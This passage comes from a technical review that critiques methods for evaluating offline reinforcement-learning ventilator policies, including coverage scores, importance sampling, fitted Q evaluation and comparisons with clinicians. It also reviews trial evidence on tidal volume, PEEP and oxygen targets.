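If the learned policy always takes the same action in a state, the divergence is minus the logarithm of the clinicians' probability for that action. For the 644 patients, it is 0.48 for 6 mL/kg, 1.17 for 8 and 5.08 for 12. It is infinite for 7 mL/kg, which had the smallest root-mean-square difference, because no clinician chose that setting. A fitted model would usually give 7 mL/kg a small probability, and the divergence would then depend heavily on how small.

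The divergence also depends on the order of the two policies in the formula. Swapping them makes it infinite for any policy that always picks one action, unless clinicians always pick the same one. In the order given above, extra variety adds little to the divergence as long as the policy sticks to common choices. This matters because *Guideline informed reinforcement learning for mechanical ventilation in critical care* (2024) found that some learned policies are more varied than clinicians.

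Volkers also used KL divergence during training to keep policies close to clinicians' choices. Policies trained this way generalized better to unseen patients than those trained with the other constraint Volkers tried, but no policy consistently outperformed clinicians.

### IntelliLung's coverage score

Yousuf and colleagues criticize histograms like those of Kondrup and colleagues for ignoring the patient's state and the other settings. As an alternative, they define the coverage score for whole state-action pairs.

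The score comes from an autoencoder, a neural network trained to reproduce its own input. In the first version of IntelliLung (2025), the input is one recorded step, which includes the patient's state, the numerical settings and the ventilation mode. The network outputs the centre and width of a bell curve for each number, and a probability for each possible mode. Training minimizes −log p(s, a) over the recorded steps, which favours narrow curves centred on the recorded values.

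Yousuf and colleagues then replace the clinician's action in each recorded state with the policy's action and take the average:

d(π) = average over recorded states s of log p(s, π(s))

For a single number x, such as a tidal volume, the bell curve gives

log p(x) = −log(σ√(2π)) − (x − μ)² / (2σ²)

where μ is the centre of the curve, σ is its width, and the π under the square root is the ordinary number 3.14.

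In the first version, the tidal volume histograms of the clinicians and the trained policies looked similar, but the coverage of tidal volume alone was −11.77 for implicit Q-learning (IQL) and −167.77 for EDAC. This is the clearest published example of how large differences for individual patients can occur despite similar histograms. The coverage values don't show what those differences are. EDAC might be giving volumes to the wrong patients, pairing them with unusual settings, or choosing values slightly different from the ones clinicians use.

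One way to find out would be to score the clinicians' own settings, but the first version has no coverage value for them. All three policies scored lowest on tidal volume, so the autoencoder may be bad at reproducing tidal volumes, including the clinicians' own. A useful test would score clinicians' settings for patients the autoencoder hasn't seen, then score the same settings after shuffling them among those patients. The shuffled settings would have exactly the same histogram, but most would be assigned to the wrong patients. If EDAC scored about as badly as the shuffled settings, that would be a serious problem.

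The scores for individual settings also don't add up to the published totals:

| Setting | IQL | CQL | EDAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidal volume | −11.77 | −70.74 | −167.77 |
| Respiratory rate | 4.37 | 0.75 | 2.49 |
| PEEP | 3.00 | −29.89 | −8.76 |
| FiO2 | 4.27 | 4.27 | 3.74 |
| Driving pressure | 3.74 | −18.04 | −4.99 |
| Sum of the five | 3.61 | −113.65 | −175.29 |
| Average of the five | 0.72 | −22.73 | −35.06 |
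| Published total | −0.38 | −28.53 | −38.13 |

The totals are much closer to the averages than to the sums. A likely reason is that the evaluation averaged the log-probabilities over the settings, as the published training code does, rather than adding them as the formula for a joint probability does. The remaining differences of 1 to 6 points would then come from the state and the ventilation mode. This explanation is a guess, but it fits all three policies reasonably well.

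In the table, nearly all of EDAC's low coverage comes from tidal volume. On the other four settings, EDAC looks closer to clinicians' choices than CQL does, with an average of −1.9 compared with −10.7, although CQL's bin conversion probably accounts for some of the gap.

None of these scores has a clinical unit. A tidal volume 1 mL/kg from the centre of the autoencoder's curve lowers the score by 2 points if the curve is 0.5 mL/kg wide and by 50 points if it is 0.1 mL/kg wide. Scores for different settings aren't comparable, because measuring PEEP on another scale would add a constant to all its scores. The averages also don't show how a difference is distributed across patients. EDAC's average score for tidal volume is 156 points below IQL's, which could mean 156 points for every patient or 15,600 points for one patient in a hundred. The mean absolute difference in mL/kg, along with a list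 of the largest gaps, would be much easier for a clinician to interpret.

A subtler problem is that the autoencoder receives the action it is scoring. A network that copies its input well can reproduce an unfamiliar action accurately and give it a high score, so high coverage is weaker evidence than it seems. In the example with stiff lungs, the autoencoder would give the reversal a low score only if it had learned to link volume with compliance. Otherwise, it could copy the 8 mL/kg it was given, which is an ordinary value on its own.

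Because Yousuf and colleagues also used coverage to select their policies, EDAC's −38.13 comes from among its best versions, and a typical version would presumably have done worse. A fair check of closeness would need a measure that was not used in the selection.

According to Papernotes, the second version (2026) replaces the autoencoder with a fitted model of the behaviour policy, which avoids the copying problem if the model predicts the action from the state alone. The new scores are on a different scale, so they can't be compared directly with the earlier −11.77 and −167.77. IQL again has the highest coverage, and EDAC's is again low. CQL had a higher estimated return than IQL in the first version, but in the second, IQL's is higher than that of the comparable form of CQL.

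The second version also compares the policies' coverage with the clinicians' own. Papernotes reports that when Yousuf and colleagues trained on eICU and HiRID and tested on MIMIC-IV, IQL's coverage was higher than the clinicians'. Although coverage measures closeness to clinicians, a policy can score higher than they do by avoiding their less common choices. Suppose clinicians choose one setting 60% of the time and another 40% of the time in some state. Their average log-probability is −0.67. A policy that always chooses the more common setting scores −0.51, even though it never chooses the other setting for patients who need it.

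### Settings that stay the same

Clinicians leave most ventilator settings unchanged from one step to the next, as the two cases published by Peine and colleagues illustrate. Clinicians made 16 changes for the first man and 5 for the second, compared with VentAI's 23 and 25. Eighteen four-hour steps allow only 17 changes to any one setting, so these must be combined totals for tidal volume, PEEP and FiO2, which together have 51 opportunities for change. Clinicians left the setting unchanged at 35 of the 51 opportunities (69%) for the first man and 46 (90%) for the second. VentAI's output stayed the same at 28 and 26.

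A rule of always keeping the current setting would therefore have matched the second man's clinicians about 90% of the time, and a learned policy with 80% agreement would have done worse. With one-hour steps, the rule would usually match even more often. An agreement figure for a ventilator policy means little without this baseline. The same is true for behaviour cloning, since a clone that receives the last setting as an input can get a high score by copying it.

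It helps to separate the steps where the clinician changed a setting from those where the clinician didn't. In the first group, the no-change rule never matches the clinician, and researchers can check whether the policy would have moved the setting in the same direction as the clinician did. In the second group, they can count how often the policy would have changed a setting the clinician left alone. They need both numbers because a policy that constantly changes settings will match many of the clinician's changes by chance.

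Some policies may lack the information to keep a setting unchanged. The patient variables that Yousuf and colleagues published for the first version include the observed tidal volume and the inspiratory pressure, but not the current PEEP or FiO2. A policy without the current PEEP can output the same value only by inferring it from the patient's condition.

Peine and colleagues also found that VentAI changed settings more often than clinicians in eICU, so the pattern wasn't limited to these two men or to MIMIC-III. They cite earlier work in which clinicians adjusted ventilators infrequently and moderately. Clinicians may adjust too little, but VentAI's design could also produce frequent changes without any clinical reason. A small change in heart rate or a laboratory value can move a patient from one of its 650 clusters to another, and nothing in the method makes neighbouring clusters have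 similar settings. A simple test would be to add small, realistic measurement errors to the inputs and count how often the output changes.

The published counts of changes compare each VentAI output with its previous one, but the patient was on the clinician's settings throughout. If a policy recommends 6 mL/kg at every step for a patient whose clinician keeps the tidal volume at 8, this method counts no changes, even though every recommendation differs from the setting in use. A clinician would want to know how far each recommendation is from the ventilator's current setting.

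The size of the changes matters as well. In data on sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, Fang and colleagues compared physicians' vasopressor doses with those of a policy trained with DDPG, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Doses above 0.75 μg/kg per minute made up 2.27% of the physicians' choices and 7.44% of the policy's. Changes of more than 0.75 between two time points made up 2.45% for physicians and 21.00% for the policy, a much larger gap than the doses alone would suggest. (The last figure is puzzling. A change that large has to start or end above 0.75, so if 7.44% of doses are that high, at most about 15% of changes should be that large. The percentages may have different denominators.)

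Ventilator settings have the same problem. A PEEP that alternates between 5 and 15 cmH2O every four hours has the same histogram as one that stays at 5 for one day and 15 the next, but the alternating PEEP drops repeatedly, and each sudden drop may let unstable air sacs collapse again.

Roggeveen and colleagues limit such jumps with a "king-knight restriction", named after the chess pieces. From a PEEP of 6–10 cmH2O with an FiO2 of 40–60%, for example, their policy can move only to certain nearby squares on the grid. It can recommend stopping ventilation only from some squares. A rule like this makes a policy's changes more like those clinicians ordinarily make. But a patient who suddenly deteriorates may need 100% oxygen immediately, and too strict a rule would delay it.

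## Using agreement with clinicians to estimate patient outcomes

None of the measures so far includes patient outcomes. If a policy sets tidal volumes 2 mL/kg lower than clinicians did, patients might do better, worse or the same. The records contain outcomes only for the settings clinicians chose, so researchers usually start with the patients whose clinicians happened to choose what the policy would have chosen.

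### Mortality plotted against the gap

The simplest method is to subtract the policy's setting from the clinician's at each recorded step, group the steps by the difference, and plot the mortality in each group. If mortality is lowest at a difference of zero and rises on both sides, the plot looks like a V or a U. Liu and colleagues found a V for all three of EZ-Vent's settings and concluded that mortality is lowest when clinicians do what the policy recommends.

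A policy that ignores the patient can produce the same V. Suppose clinicians ventilate 1,000 patients, and suppose that a change of 2 mL/kg in tidal volume makes no difference to anyone's survival. The policy always outputs 8 mL/kg:

| Patients | Clinicians' tidal volume | Mortality | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 with stiff lungs | 6 mL/kg | 35% | −2 |
| 600 without complications | 8 mL/kg | 10% | 0 |
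| 200 with severe acidosis | 10 mL/kg | 30% | +2 |

This gives a perfect V, although following the policy would save no lives. The V appears because clinicians reserve unusual settings for patients who are unusually sick. If tidal volume did matter, the policy could be harmful, since it would give patients with stiff lungs breaths a third larger.

Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, demonstrated the problem with real records. They trained a policy for giving fluids and vasopressors on 19,275 patients with sepsis from MIMIC-III, then plotted mortality against the difference between the dose given and the policy's dose. Mortality was lowest where the difference was smallest. They got the same U-shaped curve for a policy that picks doses at random and for one that never treats anybody, and for vasopressors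 the three curves were indistinguishable.

For the policy that never treats, the gap between its dose and the clinician's is the dose the patient got. Sicker patients get higher doses and die more often, so mortality rises with the gap. The curves for the other two policies look similar because of how the doses were binned. Each drug had one bin for no treatment and four for the quartiles of the doses given. Most doses were small and a few were very large, so the typical dose in each of the lower three quartiles was close to zero on the scale of the plot. The gap was therefore again roughly the dose given, unless a policy chose the top bin.

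The point about sicker patients applies fully to ventilators, but the point about bins applies less, because no patient gets a PEEP or tidal volume that is negligible next to everyone else's. Liu and colleagues plotted the gap only for EZ-Vent, although their paper also used a random policy and a policy that always picks the most common combination. Adding curves for those two policies would have been an easy test. Gottesman and colleagues recommend avoiding these plots and asking expert clinicians to check the policy.

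### How easier cases produce agreement

A more careful design weights patients so that those whose clinicians had high agreement with the policy resemble those whose clinicians had low agreement, then compares the two groups' outcomes. VentPilot is the latest ventilator policy evaluated this way. A group from Seoul National University Hospital, Mayo Clinic, Weill Cornell and NYU published it in the *Journal of Intensive Care* on 1 October 2026. The policy was developed with offline reinforcement learning and also incorporates intensivists' preferences.

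*VentPilot's ventilator-free days were an association. What would make them a benefit?* (2026), a commentary in Azra Bihorac's publication Nonalgorithmic, reports the VentPilot study's main numbers. The study included 4,296 adults: 3,002 for development, 283 for internal validation in Seoul and 1,011 for external validation at Mayo Clinic. In the weighted comparison, patients whose care was closer to VentPilot's recommendations had 5.0 more ventilator-free days in Seoul, the smaller validation group, and 3.1 more at Mayo Clinic.

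These are big differences, but nobody assigned patients to VentPilot's settings. As Nonalgorithmic points out, clinicians may simply agree with the algorithm more often when a patient is easier to manage. Here is an invented example in which the policy has no effect at all. Easier patients average 20 ventilator-free days and harder patients average 8, whatever their settings:

| | Close agreement | Less agreement |
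|---|---|---|
| Easier patients | 80 | 20 |
| Harder patients | 40 | 60 |
| Average ventilator-free days | 16 | 11 |

The patients whose clinicians' choices closely agreed with the policy's have 5 more ventilator-free days than the others because more of them are easier cases (two thirds, compared with a quarter).

If the charts show who the easier patients are, weighting removes the false benefit completely. But if the charted variables put only 75% of patients in the correct group, weighting by the charted group only reduces the false benefit from 5.0 days to 3.9. Charts can record severity quite poorly. In Liu and colleagues' eICU data, 66% of patients had missing values that needed filling in, and for those patients the median share of filled-in data was 87%.

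Agreement is likely to be higher in easier cases, because patients without complications tend to get routine settings and a policy trained to stay near the data tends to output routine settings too. Agreement can also rise as patients recover, because clinicians lower PEEP and FiO2 towards the values that most policies would also choose. If researchers average agreement over the whole stay, a patient who recovers quickly will have high agreement *because* of the recovery.

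Measuring agreement once, before the outcome, avoids the timing problem. *Comparing high-flow nasal cannula and non-invasive ventilation in critical care* did this for two treatments used to avoid putting a tube in the windpipe. The model picked one of the two when a patient first crossed a risk threshold, and the researchers checked whether its choice matched the first treatment the patient then received. At two academic centres, patients whose treatment matched had better outcomes after adjustment for age, sex, organ failure, other illnesses and predicted risk. The paper explicitly makes no causal claim, since unrecorded differences between the patients could still explain the result.

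The E-value measures how strong such an unrecorded difference would have to be to explain away an association. *ABC's of AI*, a guide for clinicians, discusses a reinforcement learning study on when to start vasopressin in septic shock, which projected an odds ratio for death of 0.81. The guide gives 1.46 as an example of an E-value, and the usual approximation gives the same value for that odds ratio. An unrecorded factor could then explain away the association if it were associated with a 1.46-fold difference in both the likelihood of treatment and the risk of death. That is a small difference in intensive care. In the table above, easier patients are twice as likely as harder ones to have close agreement.

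### Importance sampling

Importance sampling turns the idea of looking at matching patients into a formula. Each patient gets a weight:

weight = product over all steps of π(a|s) / π_β(a|s)

As before, π is the learned policy's probability and π_β is the clinicians' probability, here for the action the clinician took. The policy's estimated return is the average of weight × return over all patients.

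For the patients in the last table, with a single decision each, clinicians choose the policy's setting with probability 0.8 for easier patients and 0.4 for harder ones. An easier patient whose recorded setting matches the policy's gets a weight of 1/0.8 = 1.25, and a harder one gets 1/0.4 = 2.5. Patients whose settings don't match get zero. The estimate is (80 × 1.25 × 20 + 40 × 2.5 × 8) / 200 = 14 ventilator-free days, which is the true average for all 200 patients. The false benefit disappears because the harder patients who match also represent those who don't. This works only if the charts record whatever makes a patient easier or harder.

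Ventilation involves many decisions in a row, and the weights multiply. For a policy that always picks one action per state, a single disagreement sets a patient's weight to zero. If agreement at each step were independent of the other steps, this is what would remain after 18 four-hour decisions:

| Agreement per step | Patients who match throughout | Weight of each match | Patients needed for 100 matches |
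|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 40% | 2.5 | 250 |
| 90% | 15% | 6.7 | 670 |
| 80% | 1.8% | 56 | 5,600 |
| 70% | 0.16% | 614 | 61,000 |
| 50% | 0.0004% | 262,000 | 26 million |

These percentages are for agreement on the whole combination of settings. If the policy and the clinicians agreed 90% of the time on each of three independent settings, they would agree on all three at 73% of steps, and only 0.34% of patients would match at every step.

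Real decisions aren't independent. Clinicians often leave settings unchanged, so a patient who matches at one step will probably match at the next, and more patients may match at every step than the table suggests. But those patients will tend to be the ones whose settings hardly changed, and they may not resemble the other patients.

With so few matches, the estimate can take impossible values. Suppose there are 1,000 patients, agreement is 70% per step, and the return is +100 for survival and −100 for death. If the policy matches the clinicians' choices at every step for only one patient, who survives, the estimate is 61. With two such survivors it is 123, which is above the maximum possible return of 100. With no full matches it is 0. Gottesman and colleagues got estimates many orders of magnitude outside the possible range in their sepsis data.

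*Weighted* importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients. This keeps the estimate in range but adds some bias, and if only two patients match, the estimate is still just the average of their outcomes. *Per-decision* versions weight each reward only by the choices made up to that point, so a reward at hour 8 doesn't require agreement at hour 60. This helps if rewards are frequent, for example for oxygen saturation, but not much if the only reward is survival at the end.

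Errors in the estimated probabilities of clinicians' choices also multiply across steps. If a behaviour model gives 0.735 where the true probability is 0.70, each step's ratio is about 5% too low, and after 18 steps the weight is too low by a factor of 2.4. In the weighted version, this error cancels out if it affects all patients equally, but if it affects only the sicker patients, they count for less than half as much as they should.

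### How many patients the estimate rests on

The effective sample size shows how many patients really contribute to an estimate. A common formula is

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

Ten patients with equal weights have an effective sample size of 10. If one patient has a weight of 100 and the other nine each have a weight of 1, the effective sample size is about 1.2.

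Gottesman and colleagues used a simpler count, the number of patients with a weight above zero. For the learned policy, this averaged 25 of the 3,855 patients in the test data. Those patients' stays averaged 3.7 time steps, compared with 13 for the whole group. Even for a policy that always took the physicians' most common action in each state, the count was only 167. Researchers should report this number next to every importance sampling estimate, because readers can't tell from the estimate alone whether it is based on 25 short stays or thousands of patients.

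Patients whose treatment matched the policy can also differ from the others in risk. In one of Gottesman and colleagues' estimates, never giving fluids or vasopressors seemed to beat every other policy, including the physicians'. The only patients who matched that policy throughout had never needed treatment. In principle, the weights should correct for this by counting untreated sick patients more heavily, but the data included hardly any such patients. A ventilator policy of 5 cmH2O and 40% oxygen for everyone could look good for the same reason.

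Chance in training can even affect which patients' recorded treatment matches a policy. Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients into 100 clusters with k-means, the method VentAI uses, and trained a policy on them. When they repeated this from four other random starting points, the new policies agreed with the first on only 26% of treatment choices. Outcome estimates for two of these policies may therefore be based on quite different patients, although the data and the method are the same.

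Liu and colleagues used a weighted per-decision method to estimate hospital mortality:

| Policy | eICU | MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 14.3% | 30.6% |
| EZ-Vent | 12.1% | 29.1% |
| Random choice | 15.2% | 32.3% |
| Always the most common combination | 17.5% | 32.0% |

EZ-Vent has the lowest estimated mortality in both databases, but the other rows make the estimates hard to trust. A policy that chooses at random among 18 combinations of ventilator settings should perform very badly. In eICU, however, its estimated mortality was within a percentage point of the physicians', and it did better than they did on time in the target ranges for oxygen saturation and blood pressure. Either these settings barely affect patients or, more likely, the method doesn't separate good policies from bad ones here.

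The physicians' mortality figure of 14.3% is also odd, because actual hospital mortality in the eICU cohort was 18.2%. This gap of 3.9 points is larger than EZ-Vent's supposed benefit of 2.2 points. It might come from how Liu and colleagues converted returns into mortality. They grouped the physicians' expected returns into bins, took the observed mortality in each bin, and used that relationship to estimate the policy's mortality.

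The article reports p-values below 0.001 and a 95% confidence interval of 12.07–12.13% for EZ-Vent in eICU. With a standard deviation of 3.1 points, an interval that narrow would normally require about 40,000 independent observations, but the whole eICU cohort has only 21,595 patients. The real uncertainty must be far larger than the interval suggests, though the article gives no effective sample size.

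### Fitted Q evaluation

Fitted Q evaluation (FQE) doesn't need patients who match throughout. It learns from every recorded step, including steps where the clinician disagreed with the policy. In each round, it computes a target for every step:

target = r + γ × Q_old(s′, π(s′))

Then it fits a new Q-function to these targets by minimizing the average squared difference between Q(s, a) and the targets. The targets differ from those in Q-learning only in using the policy's own choice in the next state, π(s′), instead of the highest-valued action. After many rounds, researchers average Q(s, π(s)) over the patients' first states to estimate the policy's return.

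At the second step for the invented patient with pneumonia, the clinician chose 7 mL/kg, and at the third, the policy's output was 6 mL/kg. If the current Q-value of the policy's choice at the third step is 0.72, the target for the clinician's action at the second step is 0.75 × 0.72 = 0.54. The patient never received 6 mL/kg, so the 0.72 has to come from similar patients who did.

If there are few such patients, FQE suffers from the same extrapolation error as policy training. In the earlier example with 644 patients, FQE would give a policy of 12 mL/kg for everyone a value of 0.75, based on four patients. Importance sampling would give the same value, but each of the four would have a weight of 161, which would make the problem obvious. FQE has no weights, so its estimate doesn't show how few patients it is based on.

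Comparing the estimate with the best possible result is a useful check. Gottesman and colleagues did this for a related method that predicts a policy's return from a model of how patients change. Survival was worth +100 and death −100, the discount factor was 0.95, and patients stayed for 13 steps on average. With the actual mortality of 21%, the physicians' return should be about 0.95¹³ × (79 − 21), or 30. If every patient survived, it would be 51. The model's estimate for the learned policy was about 70. To reach that, every patient would have to survive and leave after about seven steps.

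*Doubly robust* methods combine a model with importance sampling to reduce noise, but they can overestimate how well a policy performs if the model does. The learned sepsis policy appeared better than the physicians when evaluated with a doubly robust method, but not when Gottesman and colleagues used weighted importance sampling without the model.

Kondrup and colleagues used FQE to evaluate DeepVent, and the VentPilot study used it alongside the comparison of ventilator-free days. Nonalgorithmic reports that FQE also favoured VentPilot over the clinicians. This result is measured in units of reward, so it doesn't explain the 5.0-day difference. It doesn't independently confirm the difference either, because both results rely on retrospective records, and missing information about severity could bias both in VentPilot's favour. Yu and colleagues ran policies on digital twins, which at least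 adds evidence from physiology.

### Picking the best of many policies

Developers often train many policies and keep the one with the best estimated outcomes. Roggeveen and colleagues did this on an unusually large scale. Using data from 1,118 COVID-19 admissions to Dutch ICUs, they trained 69,120 models to choose PEEP and FiO2. They evaluated each model with and without their king-knight restriction, for a total of 138,240 policies, or about 124 per admission.

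Even if all these policies were equally good, some would look much better by luck. If their errors were independent, the best estimate out of 138,240 would be more than four standard errors too high. The policies share the same patients, so their errors aren't independent and the real overestimate is smaller, but its size is hard to know. Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025) warn in *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea* that earlier work in health care often used strategies that could lead to overfitted policies and inaccurate evaluations. The basic remedy is to keep some patients out of both training and selection and to evaluate the chosen policy on them once.

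Roggeveen and colleagues added a different test, cross off-policy evaluation. Their reward combined short-term goals, such as better oxygenation, with final outcomes, such as survival and length of stay. Nobody knows the correct balance between the two, so they trained policies under six different weightings and evaluated each policy under the other five. Of the 17,182 policies that did well at first, 44% did poorly when the weighting changed.

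There is good reason to distrust an estimate based on a single reward function. But changing the reward doesn't change the patients or the clinicians' choices, so if sicker patients make a policy look good under one weighting of the reward, they may well do so under all six.

### Simulating patients from similar records

A return of −3.02 or a weight of 614 means little to a clinician. *Matching-Based Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning Applied to Mechanical Ventilation* (Lee, Mahendra and Aswani, 2024) proposes a method that instead simulates a course of treatment, with an oxygen saturation at every step. The study used 10,739 ventilation events from MIMIC-III, each with up to 18 four-hour steps.

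The simulation starts from a real patient's first state, and the policy chooses the settings. The method then looks for recorded steps at which a similar patient received similar settings, and averages what happened to those patients next:

next state = Σ (similarity × recorded next state) / (Σ similarity + λ)

The similarity is zero for any record that is too far away in state, settings or baseline risk, and λ is a small constant. The average becomes the patient's new state, the policy chooses again, and this repeats for as long as the real patient's event lasted. A clinician can judge whether the simulated saturation and settings make sense, and could in principle also look up the real patients whose records contributed to each step.

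Lee, Mahendra and Aswani compared a CQL policy with a behaviour-cloning model. Both learned from the same records, but the CQL policy's reward penalised tidal volumes of at least 10 mL/kg and FiO2 of at least 60%. In the simulations, the behaviour-cloning model chose tidal volumes that high in 24% of steps, compared with 0.8% for CQL, and FiO2 that high in 26%, compared with 12% for CQL. Among patients who ended with a saturation below 95%, saturation rose by an average of 0.63 points under CQL and fell by 0.47 under behaviour cloning.

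The saturation result is much weaker than it looks. Only 0.13% of the CQL simulations ended with saturation below 95%. The test set was a fifth of the data, or about 2,150 events, so the average rise of 0.63 points under CQL comes from about three simulated patients. The fall under behaviour cloning comes from about 41.

Under both policies, at least 98% of simulated patients ended at 95% or higher, although 13% had started at or below 95%. Averaging may explain part of this, since the average of several patients is less extreme than most individual patients. Unusual settings with no similar records are a bigger problem, because the numerator is then zero and the formula returns zero for every variable. If the variables are standardised, as the published similarity limits suggest, zero means an average patient. The simulation could therefore show a very sick patient becoming average in four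 hours on a setting that nobody had tried.

The adjustment for severity is also modest. The baseline risk is a predicted risk of death within 90 days, estimated at the start of ventilation and then held constant. Given one patient who died and one who survived, it is higher for the patient who died about 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Lee, Mahendra and Aswani also ran weighted importance sampling and FQE on the same policies. The three methods ranked the policies differently, so a developer who reported only one method could have reached a different conclusion about which policy was best. FQE gave the CQL policies higher scores than simpler decision trees, while importance sampling gave CQL without the penalty a particularly poor score. The matching method scored policies trained with the penalty above those trained without it in every pair. Lee and colleagues see this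 last result as a sign of clinical relevance, but if the evaluation subtracts the same penalty, policies trained to avoid it have a built-in advantage.

### The price of a large departure

All these methods need records of clinicians making the choices that the policy would make, and there are fewer such records the more the policy differs from clinicians. With 70% agreement per step, it takes about 61,000 patients to get 100 whose treatment matches the policy at every step. That is about as many ICU stays as MIMIC-III contains, and many of those patients were never on a ventilator. FQE and matching can combine pieces from different patients, so they don't need full matches, but they still need a patient in a similar state who got similar settings. Without one, they rely on an assumption.

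A policy that would change treatment the most therefore has the least evidence for its benefit, even if it is better. Gottesman and colleagues recommend studying only decisions with enough data, and policies that stay fairly close to what physicians do. They think it is more realistic to find out which of the clinicians' own decisions were best, and help others make them more often, than to look in old records for a brilliant treatment that no clinician ever tried.

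They also recommend policies that give some probability to several actions in each state, which leaves more patients with a weight above zero. Limiting how often the policy decides also keeps more patients. Suppose it makes only three of the 18 decisions, leaves the other 15 to clinicians, and agrees with clinicians 70% of the time on its three. If agreement on each decision is independent, about 340 of 1,000 patients would match throughout, compared with one or two for a policy that makes all 18 decisions.

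## How good a standard the recorded clinicians are

In the MIMIC-III records used to train VentAI, the mean tidal volume was 8.3 mL/kg. The records date from 2001 to 2012, after the ARDS Network trial of 2000 gave clinicians a strong reason to use smaller breaths. If the recorded clinicians were often wrong, a policy's similarity to their choices is weak evidence that it is safe.

### The tidal volume trials

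The ARDS Network investigators randomly assigned 861 patients with acute lung injury or ARDS to breaths of 12 or 6 mL/kg, with plateau pressure limits of 50 and 30 cmH2O. In the 12 mL/kg group, 39.8% of patients died before they could go home breathing on their own, compared with 31.0% in the 6 mL/kg group, or about one death fewer for every 11 patients.

Other early trials gave less clear results. *Optimizing Mechanical Ventilation Strategies in ARDS* describes an earlier trial by Amato and colleagues, in which a protective strategy lowered 28-day mortality among 53 patients, and several small trials that found no benefit. Park (2025), in *Lung-protective ventilation strategy in acute respiratory distress syndrome*, counts five trials by the end of the twentieth century, two of them favourable. Those two compared tidal volumes of 6 and 12 mL/kg, while the other three compared volumes between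 7 and 11 mL/kg. A real effect could easily be too small to detect over that narrower range.

The ARDS Network trial is therefore good evidence against 12 mL/kg, but it doesn't show whether 6 mL/kg is better than 8. A more recent review, *Acute lung injury*, adds that the high-volume groups had uncontrolled airway pressures and the low-volume groups had abnormally high respiratory rates, which may have exaggerated the benefit of a fixed low volume.

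Observational data cover the range in between. According to *Ventilator-Induced Lung Injury*, each additional 1 mL/kg above 6.5 was associated with a 23% higher death rate among ARDS patients in the ICU. If the increases compound, the death rate at 8.3 mL/kg would be about 45% higher than at 6.5. But clinicians choose volumes to suit the patient, so some of this association may come from differences between patients.

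Guidelines are stricter than the trial evidence requires. Peine and colleagues cite American and European guidance that suggests starting at 6 mL/kg in ARDS and staying below 8 mL/kg in other patients. A 2026 review, *Advances in Imaging and Physiology-Guided Personalized Care in Acute Respiratory Distress Syndrome*, still gives a range of 4–8 mL/kg for ARDS. The MIMIC-III mean of 8.3 mL/kg is above all these limits. The eICU mean of 7.5 mL/kg, from 2014 and 2015, is below 8 but well above the suggested starting value for ARDS. For the 57 kg woman, the two means correspond to 473 mL and 428 mL, compared with 342 mL at 6 mL/kg.

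It's hard to say how many of the recorded patients had ARDS, because Peine and colleagues couldn't identify them in MIMIC-III without matching chest X-rays, which the database lacked. The mean of 8.3 mL/kg therefore includes both patients who should probably have had 6 mL/kg and patients for whom 8 was acceptable.

### How often clinicians stay within the limits

In 2014, the LUNG SAFE study recorded ventilation in 459 ICUs in 50 countries. Fewer than two thirds of its ARDS patients got tidal volumes of 8 mL/kg or less. Huehn, Willemsen and colleagues (2026), in *Recorded body height and sex differences in lung-protective ventilation among adults*, cite international cohorts in which 60–75% of eligible patients got volumes within the guidelines. *Acute lung injury* reports adherence of only 20–39%, but to a stricter target of 6 mL/kg. An adherence figure is hard to interpret without its threshold,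 because a patient on 7.5 mL/kg meets the limit of 8 but misses the target of 6.

Huehn and colleagues followed 798 adults with ARDS at the university hospital in Aachen, where much of the VentAI team also worked, from 2013 to 2023. All had been on a ventilator for at least 72 hours:

| Median per patient | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Tidal volume (mL/kg) | 7.6 | 6.8 |
| Measurements at or below 8 mL/kg | 55% | 76% |
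| Measurements with driving pressure below 15 cmH2O | 46% | 65% |

Height explains most of the difference in tidal volume between women and men. When Huehn and colleagues put sex and height into the same model, sex made almost no difference, while each additional centimetre of height was associated with a tidal volume 0.034 mL/kg lower. The 15 cm difference in median height (165 cm for women and 180 cm for men) accounts for about 0.5 of the 0.8 mL/kg gap.

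Their results in millilitres show that clinicians adjusted breath size almost correctly for sex but too little for height. At the same height, a woman's predicted body weight is 4.5 kg lower than a man's, so at 7 mL/kg her breath should be 32 mL smaller. Clinicians made it 30 mL smaller. Each additional centimetre of height adds 0.91 kg of predicted weight, so the breath should grow by 6.4 mL, but it grew by only 4.0 mL. As a result, short patients received breaths that were too large for their predicted weight.

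The heights are uncertain. About half came from the patients or their relatives. The rest were "determined by physician", which could mean they were measured or estimated by eye.

Practice may improve with time, as Peine and colleagues expect. The Aachen volumes are lower than 8.3 mL/kg, but all the Aachen patients had ARDS, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Huehn and colleagues found no sign that the gap between women and men was narrowing, but their confidence interval includes changes of up to 0.09 mL/kg a year in either direction. Over ten years that comes to 0.9 mL/kg, more than the whole gap, so the data can't rule out a large improvement.

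### PEEP

The mean PEEP was 6 cmH2O in VentAI's MIMIC-III data and 6.3 in eICU. It's hard to say whether those values were too low, too high or about right. Two meta-analyses that Peine and colleagues cite provide evidence for higher PEEP in moderate and severe ARDS, but they don't establish the right level for an individual patient.

Guidelines discourage some extremes but leave open a wide range of ordinary settings. *The Acute Respiratory Distress Syndrome (ARDS)* reports that the American Thoracic Society and the European Society of Intensive Care Medicine advise against prolonged high-PEEP recruitment manoeuvres, in which clinicians hold a high pressure to reopen collapsed lung. The European society also advises against brief high-pressure manoeuvres.

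In Aachen, women with ARDS typically had a mean PEEP of 9 cmH2O, and men 10. A policy that outputs 5 for such a patient would be close to the MIMIC-III average but at about half the usual Aachen level, so how closely it appears to match clinicians depends on which clinicians are in the data.

### Oxygen

The evidence on FiO2 is better, because several very large trials have compared oxygen targets. *Conservative Oxygen Therapy in Mechanically Ventilated Critically Ill Adult Patients* (Martin, Gould and colleagues, 2025) reports the UK-ROX trial of 16,500 patients in 97 British ICUs. Half got the lowest FiO2 that kept their oxygen saturation at about 90%, and the other half got whatever FiO2 their clinicians thought best. Typical FiO2 was 31% in the first group and 35% in the second. After 90 days, 35.4% of the first group and 34.9% of the second had died. After adjustment, mortality was 0.7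 percentage points higher with the lower target, with a confidence interval from 0.7 points lower to 2.0 points higher.

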